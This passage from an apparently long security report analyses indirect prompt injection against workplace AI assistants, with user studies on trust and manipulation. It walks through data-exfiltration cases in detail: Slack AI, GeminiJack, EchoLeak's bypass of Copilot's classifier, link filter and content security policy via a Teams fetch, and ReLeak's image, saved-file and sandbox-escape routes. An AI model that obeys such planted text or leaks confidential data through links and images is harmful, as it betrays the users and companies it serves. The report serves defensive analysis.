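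An altered summary can also defeat a safeguard that relies on the user's approval. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, a since-fixed flaw in the AI browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article led the AI to produce a summary that tricked users into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS can act for its users, so it is not a text-only assistant, but here users were deceived by the text of the summary. Asking people to confirm a risky step is less useful when the information they rely on comes from the attacker.

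### Manipulation that nobody notices

Unlike a false alert, which the employee has to notice, a subtly altered answer works only if the employee doesn't notice the manipulation. Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a comparison of three bids, and one bidder has planted hostile text. The answer might leave out that bidder's penalty clause, describe a rival's delays more harshly than the bidder's own, or recommend the bidder. It would contain no suspicious link or phone number, and the manager would have to read all three bids to find the problem, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

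False alerts and slanted comparisons probably suit different attackers. A criminal can send the same false alert to thousands of people without knowing anything about them. A slanted comparison is useful only to someone who has a stake in the decision and knows it is coming up, such as a bidder or perhaps the other side in a lawsuit or merger.

Subtle manipulation is also harder to demonstrate. A screenshot of a false alert is convincing on its own, but every summary leaves something out, so a missing clause may just be the model's ordinary behaviour. To show that hostile text caused the omission, researchers would have to compare many summaries generated with and without that text. The studies of false alerts didn't do this. Researchers therefore tend to demonstrate obvious changes like alerts and poems, even if subtler ones are just as easy to produce.

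The best evidence of attempted quiet manipulation comes from "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Such a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to favour the company in future. Microsoft (2026) calls this practice AI recommendation poisoning. If the assistant saves the instruction in its memory, the instruction may affect answers on other subjects weeks later.

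The user's click submits the outsider's text as the user's own request, whereas a hostile email works only if the assistant treats an outsider's words as the user's. The user gets the summary they wanted and has no obvious reason to look further.

Microsoft found the prompts by examining AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. The 31 companies behind them came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. In some prompts, the companies asked only to be a source for future citations. In the most aggressive, they tried to put complete marketing copy, including product features and selling points, into the assistant's memory.

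Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose sellers promote them as a way to get websites cited more often in AI answers. It compares the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that displays unwanted advertising. A reader can recognise an advertisement and discount it, but these buttons could cause a company's claim about itself to return later as the assistant's advice. Trust transfer could then mislead the reader as it does in a false alert. Many of the people who installed the buttons may have thought of them as marketing.

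Microsoft gives no success rate for the prompts, saying only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. It could also have missed many of the buttons, because it looked at links in email and most of the buttons are on websites.

In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a chief financial officer asks an assistant to research cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Clicking a summary button on a blog weeks earlier had biased the assistant toward that supplier, but the officer has forgotten doing it. Nobody has documented a loss like this, but the example shows why a long delay helps the manipulator, since few people would connect the recommendation with the button.

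A risk estimate depends heavily on who the victim is. Nassi and colleagues rated disinformation planted in Gemini's memory as a low risk, with a negligible financial impact and only a minor effect on the user's state of mind. That may be reasonable for someone using Gemini at home, but their scale counts any loss above $10,000 as critical, and a company could easily lose that much on a badly chosen supplier.

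Many of the websites have comment sections or forums. Microsoft raises the possibility, which it did not test, that once an assistant has learned to treat a site as authoritative, it might also trust whatever strangers write there. A company that only wanted more recommendations could then have made it easier for someone else to mislead its customers.

Planted memories are easier to find than a slanted summary, because most assistants let users read and delete their stored memories, while a hostile email that alters a single answer leaves no entry there. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can find saved memories in the personalisation settings. Security teams can also search their mail and chat logs for links that open an assistant with suspicious requests.

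Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it is recommending something and to request references. This may expose an unsupported recommendation. But the assistant would draw on the same memory for its explanation, and the references could lead back to the company that planted the recommendation. The chief financial officer would learn more by checking the supplier against a source the assistant did not choose.

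## How far people follow what an assistant tells them

The product demonstrations do not show how many employees would act on an altered answer. Permiso did not test trust transfer on readers, and no published trial appears to have compared how staff respond to the same false alert in an email and in an assistant's summary. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary phishing, chatbots with hidden aims, and how much readers trust text from AI.

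### How often staff fall for phishing emails

An altered summary helps an attacker only if it fools more people than the email alone would. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites simulations in which roughly 9% to 20% of people fell for a phishing email. It also cites Rozema and Davis, who found that training did not significantly reduce clicks among 12,511 employees.

The share of people who click a phishing link depends heavily on the email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with 112 participants, 19% to 28% clicked a link in a generic phishing email, 30% to 44% in one written by a GPT model, and 69% to 79% in one designed with a manual method. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeat an industry figure of up to 54% for campaigns that use AI, against about 12% for traditional ones, though this compares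 a maximum with a typical rate. An assistant's summary could raise the click rate a lot for a mediocre phishing email, but there is less room to raise it for a very good one.

### What readers look for

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an earlier survey in which people saw one phishing email and said how likely they were to respond. Those who paid attention to the sender and the grammar were less susceptible. People were more susceptible if they paid attention to the subject line and signs of urgency, or if they had a heavy email load. An altered summary removes both protective cues, because the assistant writes fluently and the false alert has no visible sender. People with a heavy email load also have the most reason to ask for summaries.

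Other cues come from the reader's own job. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for each of them. At the first of four levels, the model had only the employer's name. The second level added the participant's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker's first name and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

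The average rating rose from 56.6 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and the share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in the share who would open the link. Among people who would not open it, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, so a company might hear about the more personal emails less often.

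Details made an email more convincing if they fitted the person's real work and less convincing otherwise. One participant rejected an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which they never wrote. The strongest warning sign was a message arriving through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about how a message arrived, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected a phone call or a Teams message. About three quarters of the comments on what the email asked for were also negative.

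The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, and they saw no genuine emails for comparison. Their stated intentions are therefore weak evidence of how many would click at work, although the differences between the levels are still informative. An assistant's summary might avoid some of the mistakes that revealed these emails as fake, since it can surround a false alert with accurate details that the outsider never knew. But the request itself could still deter people from complying.

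### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version gave unbiased help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Some participants were choosing a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others were deciding how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

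In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second version and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract instead gives 62.3% for the second version and 35.8% for the neutral one. The effect is large with either set of figures, between 24 and 33 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% with the second version and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one.

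The tactics added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden aim, and they may have made the aim easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted in the version with tactics, compared with 13.2% in the version without them. Most people still found both versions helpful.

These decisions were hypothetical and about unbranded products, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly. The model could also persuade them over a long conversation and had been given their personality traits, whereas a hostile email may influence only one summary. Still, choosing among four products with limited information is fairly similar to comparing bids, and the neutral group's results show that the effect did not come simply from talking to an AI.

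*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments involved small amounts of money and covered public policy, two investment funds and two health supplements. About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. These instructions also called for manipulative tactics in half of the conversations and prohibited deception in the other half.

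Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who did not. Among people who initially preferred the other fund and talked to the model with manipulative instructions, 327 changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 changed and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54, or about 3.4, compared with 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for health.

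The counts also give simple percentages for the cards and for the model with manipulative instructions:

| Topic | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: model | Committed money: cards | Committed money: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed people's opinions much more than what they did with their money, and the difference in money was statistically significant only in finance. Even that result is only indirect evidence that people followed the model's advice, because participants staked a small bonus on their own final choice of funds. It shows that they were more confident in their choice, whether or not they had followed the advice.

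The model with manipulative instructions used tactics such as fear and guilt in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it was not significantly more persuasive on that topic. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. This does not prove that fear backfires, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. But it gives some reason to think that a calm, slanted comparison could work better than an alarming notice.

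When people already leaned towards a supplement, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened that preference less than static health cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. They also found large differences between India and the other two countries, so a multinational company cannot assume that a result from an office in one country applies to an office in another.

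### Handing over information

An altered answer can also ask the employee for personal details, as in the proof of concept that NIST cites. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 502 people, who thought the study was about their experience of chatting. Each person talked to one randomly assigned chatbot, which had either ordinary instructions or instructions to collect personal information. Some of the malicious chatbots simply asked, some gave useful help first, and some offered sympathy and relatable stories.

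People disclosed significantly more information to chatbots using any of the three malicious approaches than to the ordinary chatbot, partly because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for any. A voluntary form is a better comparison. On the form, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of people using the malicious chatbots.

People were more honest with some of the chatbots than with others. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, and 33 of them had talked to either the chatbot that simply asked for information or the one that gave help first. The sympathetic chatbot collected less information than these two, but participants seldom lied to it and trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot.

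People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. An employee might be more careful with a password or a client's name, but might also assume that the employer's own assistant was entitled to ask for it. The experiment can't show which tendency is stronger, because its participants weren't using an employer's tool or handling colleagues' confidential information.

### Accepting flawed work

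Programmers who use an assistant's code are closer to the workplace case, because they put its output straight into their work. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave two programming tasks to 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training. All used ChatGPT, which the researchers had tampered with in one of two ways so that participants would receive code with security flaws. Seven of the eight people in one group and 10 of the 13 in the other submitted code with both flaws.

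Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One submitted flawed code anyway. The other submitted clean code, but thought a previous participant's text had been left on the clipboard and did not suspect an attack.

Ryu and colleagues describe no comparison group with an untampered ChatGPT, so some participants might have submitted flawed code without any attack. In the larger group, the pasted code could also differ from what ChatGPT had shown, so reading the answer carefully would not have been enough to catch the flaw. The smaller group is therefore the better parallel to an altered summary, but it had only eight people. Participants also had no colleague to review their code, though they might at work.

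Participants who said they had considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious submitted fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). But they reported this after the tasks, and with 21 participants, a few different answers could change the result.

### Distrust of AI

Trust transfer assumes that readers already have some trust in the assistant, and many people say they distrust AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants' average trust in comments was 2.93 with an AI label and 2.83 with no label, while a human label raised trust significantly above both. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), readers rated the credibility of AI-generated health dialogues. The average rating was 4.11 among those who recognised that the dialogues came from an AI and 4.18 among those who thought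 a human was involved. Neither result suggests that people trust text more because an AI wrote it.

However, both studies are about AI in general. An employee who has used the company's assistant for months and found its summaries accurate has a better reason to trust it than someone reading a stranger's comment with an AI label. Most online experiments may be too short for that kind of trust to develop.

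Distrust may also protect people less than they expect. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they preferred user reviews to AI summaries and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. Telling employees to be sceptical may do little if they are already sceptical but don't notice when an AI's output influences them.

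The reader's own knowledge seems to matter more. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested AI advice with explanations that were sometimes deliberately misleading. People who based their trust on the explanation trusted sound and misleading advice about equally, while people who relied on their own knowledge trusted the misleading advice much less. Those who judged the AI itself reported low trust in both cases, so their scepticism did not help them tell good advice from bad. By the same logic, a purchasing manager who knows the suppliers well should be harder to mislead than one who is new to the job.

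Averages across the public may understate the risk among regular users. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes only among participants who trusted AI enough, and changing intended behaviour required even more trust. Employees who choose to use an assistant probably trust it more than those who avoid it.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing supporting passages made answers seem more trustworthy, but only for factual or technical questions. Many workplace questions are factual, so real references for the accurate part of a summary might also make a false notice below it more believable.

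*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, a survey of 489 participants, found that automated advice based on an email's own features was more effective than generic guidance on phishing. An attacker who alters an assistant's summary could exploit people's willingness to follow such advice.

### Repeated warnings and lasting effects

Habituation, the tendency to stop responding to something after seeing it many times, could make a false alert less effective wherever it appears. Francia and colleagues collected 43 comments that urgency made a message more convincing and 39 that it made a message less convincing. None of these experiments repeated the same alert over several weeks, which would be the obvious way to measure habituation.

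These studies also provide little evidence of how long the effects last. Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. both measured opinions straight after the conversation. How long the effect lasts hardly matters for a false alert, because the employee has to be fooled only long enough to type a password. It matters much more for a planted recommendation, which has to influence a buyer until the contract is signed.

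### The missing trial

To measure trust transfer, researchers could randomly assign employees to see the same harmless imitation of a security alert in one of four places:

- an email from an outside sender
- a plain text panel that shows neither the sender nor any sign of AI
- the end of an assistant's summary, as if the assistant had written it
- a summary that attributes the alert to the sender.

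The plain panel is necessary because an altered summary does two things at once. It hides the sender and presents the words as the assistant's own. If *p* is the share of each group that follows the link, then:

*p*(summary) − *p*(email) = [*p*(panel) − *p*(email)] + [*p*(summary) − *p*(panel)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of no longer seeing who sent the message, and the second is the effect of trust transfer. The fourth group would show how much naming the sender restores people's caution.

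The trial would need far more people than the EviLLM study. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 15% followed the link in the email, which is within Litvak's range, detecting a rise to 25% would take about 250 people per group, and detecting a rise to 20% would take about 900.

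Everyone should see the alert during the same task, such as working through a set of messages. If employees chose whether to ask for a summary, the groups would differ in how much they trusted and used the assistant. How often people ask for summaries in real life is worth measuring separately, since an attacker needs the employee both to see the alert and to act on it.

The researchers should record what people do, including whether they report the alert or check it another way, rather than ask what they would do. Some of the alerts should be genuine, because a group that ignored every warning would otherwise look safe. The researchers should also check whether participants believed the set-up. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 50 people were meant to believe that a human teaching assistant had written their feedback, but 23 of them did not.

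Researchers can do this without attacking a real assistant by placing the alert in a test copy of its display. The linked page doesn't need to store anything people type. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending personalised deception to real workplaces. A trial with a generic alert and the employer's permission would carry less risk, particularly if participants learned the purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data, as they could in the study by Zhan and colleagues.

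Testing the effect of slanted answers would need a separate trial, in which buyers compared three bids using either an accurate summary or one that favoured one bidder. The trial could use the compliance rate from *AI Watchdog* (2026), which is the share of steered decisions in which a person picks the favoured option. Some buyers would choose the favoured bidder anyway, so the effect of the slant is the difference in how often the two groups choose that bidder. Researchers could also record who opened the original bids and ask the buyers to choose again a few weeks later.

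## How an answer carries confidential data out

An attacker can sometimes steal data through an assistant's answer when the employee has only asked an ordinary question. This depends less on the employee believing the answer than deception does, since a false answer does damage only if the employee believes it. To steal data, the injected text must make the model write something confidential into its answer, and that part of the answer must then reach an outsider who can't see the employee's screen.

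### Ways out of the company

The employee can carry the data out by copying or forwarding the assistant's text. Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a draft reply to a supplier, and hostile text in the supplier's email makes the assistant mention a rival supplier's price. If the manager sends the draft without reading it carefully, the price leaves the company in an ordinary email. Removing links and images from the assistant's answers would not prevent this, but the attack depends on the manager not noticing the price. The best-documented leaks use links and images instead.

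Links and images can carry data in their web addresses. An address begins with the name of a server, and the rest specifies what the visitor wants from it, such as a page or the results for a search term. The server receives the whole address and usually logs it. If the model writes a password into the second part, anyone who opens the address sends the password to the server's owner, who can read it in the log. Software limits the length of an address, so one request can carry a password, a price or a few sentences more easily than a long report.

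A link leaks data only if the employee clicks it, but an image can leak data without a click because the browser requests it automatically. Many email programs block images from unknown senders because loading one can reveal to the sender that someone has opened the message.

### Slack AI and the clicked link

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, from August 2024, describes an early workplace example of the clicked link. The attack exploited Slack AI, a feature that answers questions about messages in the chat app Slack. It targeted an API key, which works like a password that one program uses to access another.

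A developer had saved the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker belonged to the same Slack workspace but could not open that channel, so they created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted hostile instructions there. Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the user had never joined. When the developer asked for the key, Slack AI pulled both the key and the attacker's instructions into its context. It then displayed what looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server.

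The attacker did not need to know the key or what kind of secrets the developer kept, because the developer's question brought the key into the assistant's context. The attack still depended on trust transfer. Someone who has just asked for a login credential may find it natural to be asked to log in again, although hovering over the link would have revealed an unfamiliar address.

Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel, so its references did not point to the hostile message, which also did not appear on the first page of search results. In a variation that used an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

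PromptArmor reported on 14 August that a public message could make Slack AI leak a private one. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because every member of a workspace is meant to be able to search and read its public channels. This was true but did not address the leak of private messages. Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

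The attacker in this demonstration had to be a member of the workspace, so it does not quite fit the threat model of an outsider who can only send text. But on the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could now attack through a malicious document that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack. It had done its testing before the change, so it had not confirmed this. Administrators could turn the file feature off.

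### GeminiJack and the image that loads itself

GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, let an attacker steal company data without requiring a click. A shared budget document contained instructions for the assistant to search the company's data for sensitive terms and put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server. When an employee's ordinary search retrieved these instructions, the assistant included the image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the data to the server while trying to load the image.

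In the Slack AI attack, the developer had asked for the key that was stolen. With GeminiJack, the injected text specified what to search for, so an employee who asked about budgets could leak unrelated data. For every question, the assistant could draw on any source the company had already connected, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs. A company that connected more sources to get better answers also exposed more data to this attack.

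The theft would have been hard to spot because browsers request images constantly. Noma, which found the flaw, said data loss prevention tools, which check for confidential data leaving a company, were not designed to detect leaks by an assistant.

Noma found and reported the flaw in June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google confirmed receipt in August and worked with Noma on a fix, and Noma published its findings on 8 December. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search tools, worked with their retrieval and indexing systems, and completely separated the two products. These changes affect what the assistant retrieves, whereas most fixes for this kind of flaw close the route data leaves by.

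Google has also restricted this route in at least some products. While testing other Gemini features, Tenable noticed that Gemini no longer displayed outside images or handled outside links the way it once had. Either Gemini Enterprise lacked this protection when Noma tested it, or the protection did not cover the image Noma used. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard in one Gemini product also works in another.

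### How EchoLeak got past four controls

Microsoft had already restricted links and images in Copilot when Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak. The researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The attack had to defeat four controls, if the need for a click counts as one. Goldman calls Copilot an agent, but the attack did not need it to send a message, run code or change a file, so a text-only assistant with the same weaknesses would have been just as exposed.

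Reddy and Gujral analysed EchoLeak from public information and did not reproduce it, so most of what is known about why each control failed comes from Ravia, whose team found the flaw.

Microsoft's injection classifier checked incoming text for attempts to instruct an AI and was supposed to block them before they reached the model. The EchoLeak email got through because its instructions could pass for requests to its human recipient. Ordinary business email is full of requests, and a classifier that blocked them all would make Copilot useless for email. The classifier judged the wording, which may not show whether a request is meant for a colleague or a machine. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train a classifier on, and that attacks can vary endlessly in subject, tone and language. He considers detection inherently difficult, though not impossible.

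Copilot deleted links to outside websites from the model's answer before the employee could click them, but kept links to internal pages. The model writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images, and the app turns this into a formatted page. Markdown allows more than one way of writing a link, and Copilot's filter did not recognise all of them. The program that displayed the answer did, so a link that the filter missed could still appear on the employee's screen as a working link. This kind of gap can arise whenever one program checks text and another interprets it by slightly different rules.

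At this stage, Aim Labs could steal data only if the employee clicked the link, as in the Slack AI attack. This gives a company some protection, since some employees will ignore the link and others will notice the strange address. Aim Labs removed the need for a click by making the model write an image instead, which browsers load automatically. The link filter was also supposed to catch outside images, but it had the same gap for them.

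The content security policy still blocked the theft. This policy, which a website sends to the browser, lists the sites from which the page may load images and other content. The browser checks the list before requesting an image. The attacker's server was not on it, so the browser did not send the request or the confidential data in its address.

Microsoft's list of approved sites for Copilot had about 30 distinct entries, most of them for its own services. More than a third of the entries covered a whole family of sites instead of a single one. Aim Labs searched the approved services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites and shared files, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams that worked without this step.

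The employee's browser requested an image from the Teams service, which the content security policy allowed. The URL of that request contained a second URL, which pointed to the attacker's server and included the confidential data. Teams fetched the second URL and thereby sent the data to the attacker. The policy worked as designed, but it restricts only which servers the browser contacts, and the request to the attacker's server came from Teams.

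Several layers of protection can look safer than they are. If four independent controls each stopped nine attacks out of ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all of them. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker studies each control until it finds a gap, as Aim Labs did, instead of sending thousands of emails and hoping one gets through. A gap in a fixed rule, such as a link filter or an approved list, stays open to everyone who knows about it until the vendor closes it.

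### What EchoLeak exposed

EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker did not have to know what the context contained, because they could use the injected text to ask the model for the most sensitive item.

Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. File permissions worked as intended, because the employee was allowed to read everything involved. Ravia argues that the security field needs narrower terms like this one because they lead to specific defences. He compares it to the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once researchers had distinguished stack overflows from related errors, they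 could develop the stack canary, a protection that makes most stack overflow attacks impossible.

Such a clear line is harder to draw for a language model. If the purchasing manager asks whether a supplier's offer fits the budget, Copilot has to use the supplier's email and the company's internal figures together. EchoLeak differs because the outsider, not the employee, decided how to combine outside content with internal data. A defence would have to determine what the employee had agreed to, which an ordinary question often leaves unclear.

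The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) with a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Copilot flaw that Permiso reported in 2026 scored 7.1. Exploiting that flaw required a click from the victim, which probably explains part of the difference, because CVSS gives lower scores to attacks that need the victim to act.

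When EchoLeak became public, Willison described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". That description fits its basic method, which is to hide stolen data in a web address. EchoLeak's advance was to get past the defences vendors had built against this method, without needing the employee to click.

### Five months to a fix

Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft completed the fix that month. Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' findings both came out on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

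Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim Labs kept its findings private until the fix was complete.

Microsoft said that no customers were affected and thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", but its statement does not explain how it checked. Microsoft was probably better able to check than anyone else, because data stolen by the final version of the attack would have passed through its own Teams service. A customer that examined its network traffic would have seen only an employee's browser contacting Microsoft, which happens all day in a company that uses Microsoft 365.

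Having no known victims is different from having been safe. Ravia thinks companies that used Copilot were very likely at risk until the fix.

Some of Microsoft's later changes limited what an outsider's email could contribute to an answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot began stripping embedded images and some kinds of links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, which makes Copilot safer but less useful.

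### ReLeak

In 2026, the same research team found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team, now called Cato AI Labs, published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an unopened email that got past Microsoft's protections against injection.

The three attacks differed in how the data left, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

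| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Microsoft's Bing service | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Link in a saved file | Microsoft's background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | Code run by Copilot | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The image attack was very similar to EchoLeak, but it used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, instead of Teams. Copilot put confidential data in an image's address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data on. Bing had already been on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025, and SearchLeak, a one-click attack, had used it in the same way before ReLeak, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*.

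In the saved-file attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers contacted that address when they processed the new file in OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A content security policy does not stop this attack because it applies only to the browser, and the request came from Microsoft's servers.

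The saved-file attack falls just outside the text-only category, though this is debatable. Saving a file changes what is in the company's storage, which an assistant that can only write answers in a chat window cannot do. The attack could still be counted as text-only because the theft depended on text, and an employee who asks for a report as a Word document may think of the file as just another form of answer. An assistant that cannot send email but can create files is still exposed to the attack.

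The code interpreter attack clearly falls outside this report's scope. Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its CVSS severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

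Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft therefore took between four and about seven weeks to fix the code interpreter, and roughly 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the others. The code interpreter may have been quicker to fix because a sandbox should have no network access, so the correct behaviour is clear. Bing and the file-processing service may have legitimate reasons to contact outside addresses, and Microsoft would have had to block the attack without breaking those uses. All three fixes took less time than the fix for EchoLeak.

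Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, as it did with EchoLeak. Antipov could not confirm public severity scores for the image and saved-file flaws, so it is unclear how their severity compares with EchoLeak's score of 9.3.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests in response. Attackers could automate the search for gaps in the same way. How much time this saves is unknown, but automation could make it riskier for vendors to leave known types of gap open.

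Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The two image attacks support this view, since the researchers found a route that worked in almost the same way as one Microsoft had already fixed. The other two attacks used features that EchoLeak had not needed, and they show how new abilities can create new routes even while a vendor is closing old ones.

### Approved services that fetch outside addresses

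EchoLeak and ReLeak's image attack exploit the same flaw in approved lists, which has little to do with language models. The list is supposed to limit where data can go, but it fails if any service on it will fetch an outside address for anyone.

Let *A* be the set of approved sites, and let *F*(*s*) be the set of sites that an approved service *s* will contact on request. The browser checks only that its own request goes to a member of *A*. The data, however, can reach:

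*R* = *A* ∪ *F*(*s*₁) ∪ *F*(*s*₂) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*s*ₙ)

A list of approved services works as intended if none of them will fetch other addresses, because data can then reach only the services on the list. If even one will fetch any address on the web, data can reach the entire web, however carefully someone chose the other entries. In EchoLeak, that service was part of Teams.

These services usually exist for good reasons. An app that previews links has to fetch the linked pages, and a search engine has to collect images from other websites. The mistake is to approve a service because of who owns it without checking what it will do on request. A large company can easily make this mistake, since the people who maintain one product's list of approved services may not know about a preview feature another team has built.

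Security specialists knew this problem as server-side request forgery long before AI assistants existed. An outsider gets a server to send a request the outsider has chosen. The Next Web concludes from EchoLeak, SearchLeak and another Copilot attack that prompt injection makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again. A preview service that fetches any address may do little harm while only employees and ordinary apps use it, but it becomes much more useful to an outsider once a model with access to confidential data can write the addresses.

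Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter content security policy that approves only the company's own sites and avoids entries covering whole families of sites. In a table comparing defences, they mark a strict policy as effective against the kind of gap EchoLeak used in Teams, but they ran no experiments. Teams was one of Microsoft's own sites, so a shorter list of approved sites would have stopped the attack only if it had left out Teams. They also recommend restricting what such services may fetch, which addresses the fault more directly.

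Content security policies are still worth having because they can make an attack harder to develop. In the attacks on Slack AI and Gemini Enterprise, the employee's browser contacted the attacker's server directly. Copilot's policy blocked that for images, so Aim Labs had to search for a Microsoft service that would pass the data on, and the first one it found still needed the employee's help. The policy offered no protection once someone had found the Teams service.

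A customer can do little about this fault. Microsoft writes the policy for Copilot's page and runs the services it approves, and a company that blocked Teams or Bing on its own network would also block its employees' normal work. In the saved-file attack, the data travelled from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without crossing the customer's network. Even for a vendor, checking every approved service once isn't enough, because any of them could later gain a feature that fetches outside addresses, with no change to the policy.

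## Leaks that begin with one click on a genuine link

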